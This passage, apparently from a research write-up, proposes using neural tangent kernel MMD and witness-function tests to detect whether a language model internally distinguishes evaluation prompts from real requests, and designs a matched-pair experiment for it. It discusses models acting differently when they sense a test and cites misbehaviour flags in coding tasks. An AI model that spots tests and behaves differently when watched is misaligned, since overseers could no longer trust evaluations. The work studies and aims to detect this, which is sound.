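Here x and x′ range over the first collection and y and y′ over the second. The statistic is large when inputs resemble their own collection more than the other one. For the eNTK of a single output, it simplifies to

MMD² = ‖ḡ_X − ḡ_Y‖²

where ḡ_X and ḡ_Y are the average gradients of the two collections. In the small example network, comparing A alone with C alone gives 2 + 2 − 0 = 4.

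Averaging over many inputs reduces the effect of topic. In the example with a 1% test direction, if we average over 1,000 tests and 1,000 real requests on the same topics, the topic parts cancel and MMD² is 0.04. Even if all 2,000 topics were different, they would add only about 0.002. But the two collections must have the same mix of subjects. If all maths prompts shared one topic direction and made up 30% of the tests but only 10% of the real requests, that imbalance would add about 0.04, as much as the test direction does.

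In *Neural Tangent Kernel Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, Cheng and Xie (2021) run such a test without building the kernel matrix. They briefly train a network to raise its output on one collection and lower it on the other. If the training is short enough, the change in the output on any input approximates that input's average similarity to the first collection minus its average similarity to the second. They call this the witness function, and it shows where the collections differ. In one experiment with handwritten digits, they mixed extra copies of certain 1s into one collection, and the witness function picked out the region that had become more common.

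To test whether a difference is larger than chance would produce, they train on half of the data and compute the witness function on the other half. They then shuffle the second half's labels many times, which requires no further training. They also describe a version for when one collection is much larger than the other, which would suit a developer with plenty of test prompts but few real requests it is allowed to examine.

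The method worked well on some artificial data and badly on other data. In one comparison with 2,000 training samples, it detected the difference 95.9% of the time. On a different pair of distributions, it detected the difference only 17.9% of the time with 8,000 samples, compared with 92.9% for a network trained for one pass to tell the collections apart. *Differentially Private Neural Tangent Kernels for Privacy-Preserving Data Generation* (2023) cites evidence that such tests can be competitive with kernels learned for the problem, so performance apparently depends a lot on the data.

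Cheng and Xie use a small network with random starting weights. To study evaluation awareness, we would need the language model's trained weights instead. The eNTK version also compares only average gradients. If half the tests moved the gradient in one direction and the other half moved it equally far in the opposite direction, MMD² would be zero.

### An experiment that could settle the question

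The most important requirement is pairs of prompts that make the same request and differ only in signs of being a test. Each request should appear in both casual and benchmark format, so that format can't stand in for purpose. For a request to fix a function that sorts dates wrongly, the four versions might be:

| | No sign of a test | Sign of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Casual format | A user pastes code from a hotel's booking system | The same message, with the file in a folder named "eval_tasks" |
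| Benchmark format | A structured task with a customer's ticket number | The same task with a number of points for a correct answer |

The same person or model should write all four versions, and the model under study should write every reply, because of the traces that Li and colleagues found. Each request also needs control edits of similar length that are unrelated to evaluation, such as a different folder name or ticket number. Any edit changes the gradient somewhat, and with enough data a two-sample test will detect even a trivial change. To be useful, the result would have to show that signs of evaluation shift the gradients considerably more than control edits do.

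The output must be the same kind of quantity for every prompt. One choice is the model's average raw score for the tokens of a fixed reply, with the same reply for all versions of a request. This prevents the next word from differing between the collections. The procedure could then follow Cheng and Xie:

1. Divide the requests into two halves.
2. On the first half, subtract the average gradient of the versions without signs of a test from the average gradient of the versions with them.
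3. Move the weights a tiny distance in that direction and record how much the output changes on each prompt in the second half.
4. Subtract the average change on the versions without signs of a test from the average change on the versions with them.
5. Swap the labels at random within each pair, recompute the result, and repeat this many times to see how often chance gives one as large.

Swapping labels within pairs makes better use of matched prompts than shuffling all the labels, as Cheng and Xie do. The test needs only one gradient for each prompt in the first half and two runs of the model for each prompt in the second. It would require labels for which version each prompt is, but not for what the model recognised. Clustering the same gradients without labels would separately test whether the distinction emerges by itself, and could use the differences within pairs, where most of the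 topic's effect cancels.

Perturbing the weights offers a complementary check. The evaluation prompts would form the trusted set, and the detector would score each real request by how closely its loss moves with theirs. This doesn't depend on any single test looking unusual. Held-out tests on the same topics would show what a normal score is. A real request with a low score might depend on weights that the tests barely exercise. Even if the cause turned out to be an unfamiliar subject, the low score would identify a gap in the tests.

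Researchers should hold out whole formats until the end of the analysis. If they choose the layers and settings using multiple-choice questions and short chats, they should report results on a very different format, such as long tasks with tools, because a model's behavior can differ between formats. Donnelly and colleagues' model wrote its symbol on most MMLU questions but on only 6.3% of the tasks in AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for agents, even when told that it was being evaluated.

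Their model would also be a good place to start because it supplies a label for each prompt. The witness function would have to predict the symbol with an AUROC above 0.717 to beat the best existing method. The fixed replies should not contain the symbol, or the gradients could reflect how the model writes it rather than the recognition that comes before. Because researchers trained the model to write the symbol, the method would still need to be tested on models without such training. The baselines should include a probe built from the same pairs, a direct question to the model, and a simple classifier that uses only the text. If the text classifier did as well as the witness function on the unseen formats, the gradients would have added nothing.

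Finally, researchers need to check whether the model behaves differently on the two versions of each request. Among the studies that Donnelly and colleagues review, some changed safety-related behaviour by strengthening or weakening a model's awareness of being tested, while another found at most small effects when it added or removed explicit mentions of testing in open models' reasoning. If only the gradients differ, the tests may still be a fair guide to the model's behaviour. A kernel that doesn't distinguish two versions on which the model behaves differently has failed to capture the relevant difference.

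This check could need more data than the rest of the experiment. It takes roughly 1,100 prompts of each version to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 2% rate of misbehaviour from a 4% rate, at the usual 5% false-alarm rate. Serious misbehaviour is much rarer. In OpenAI's 54,218 replayed coding tasks, Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol 73.
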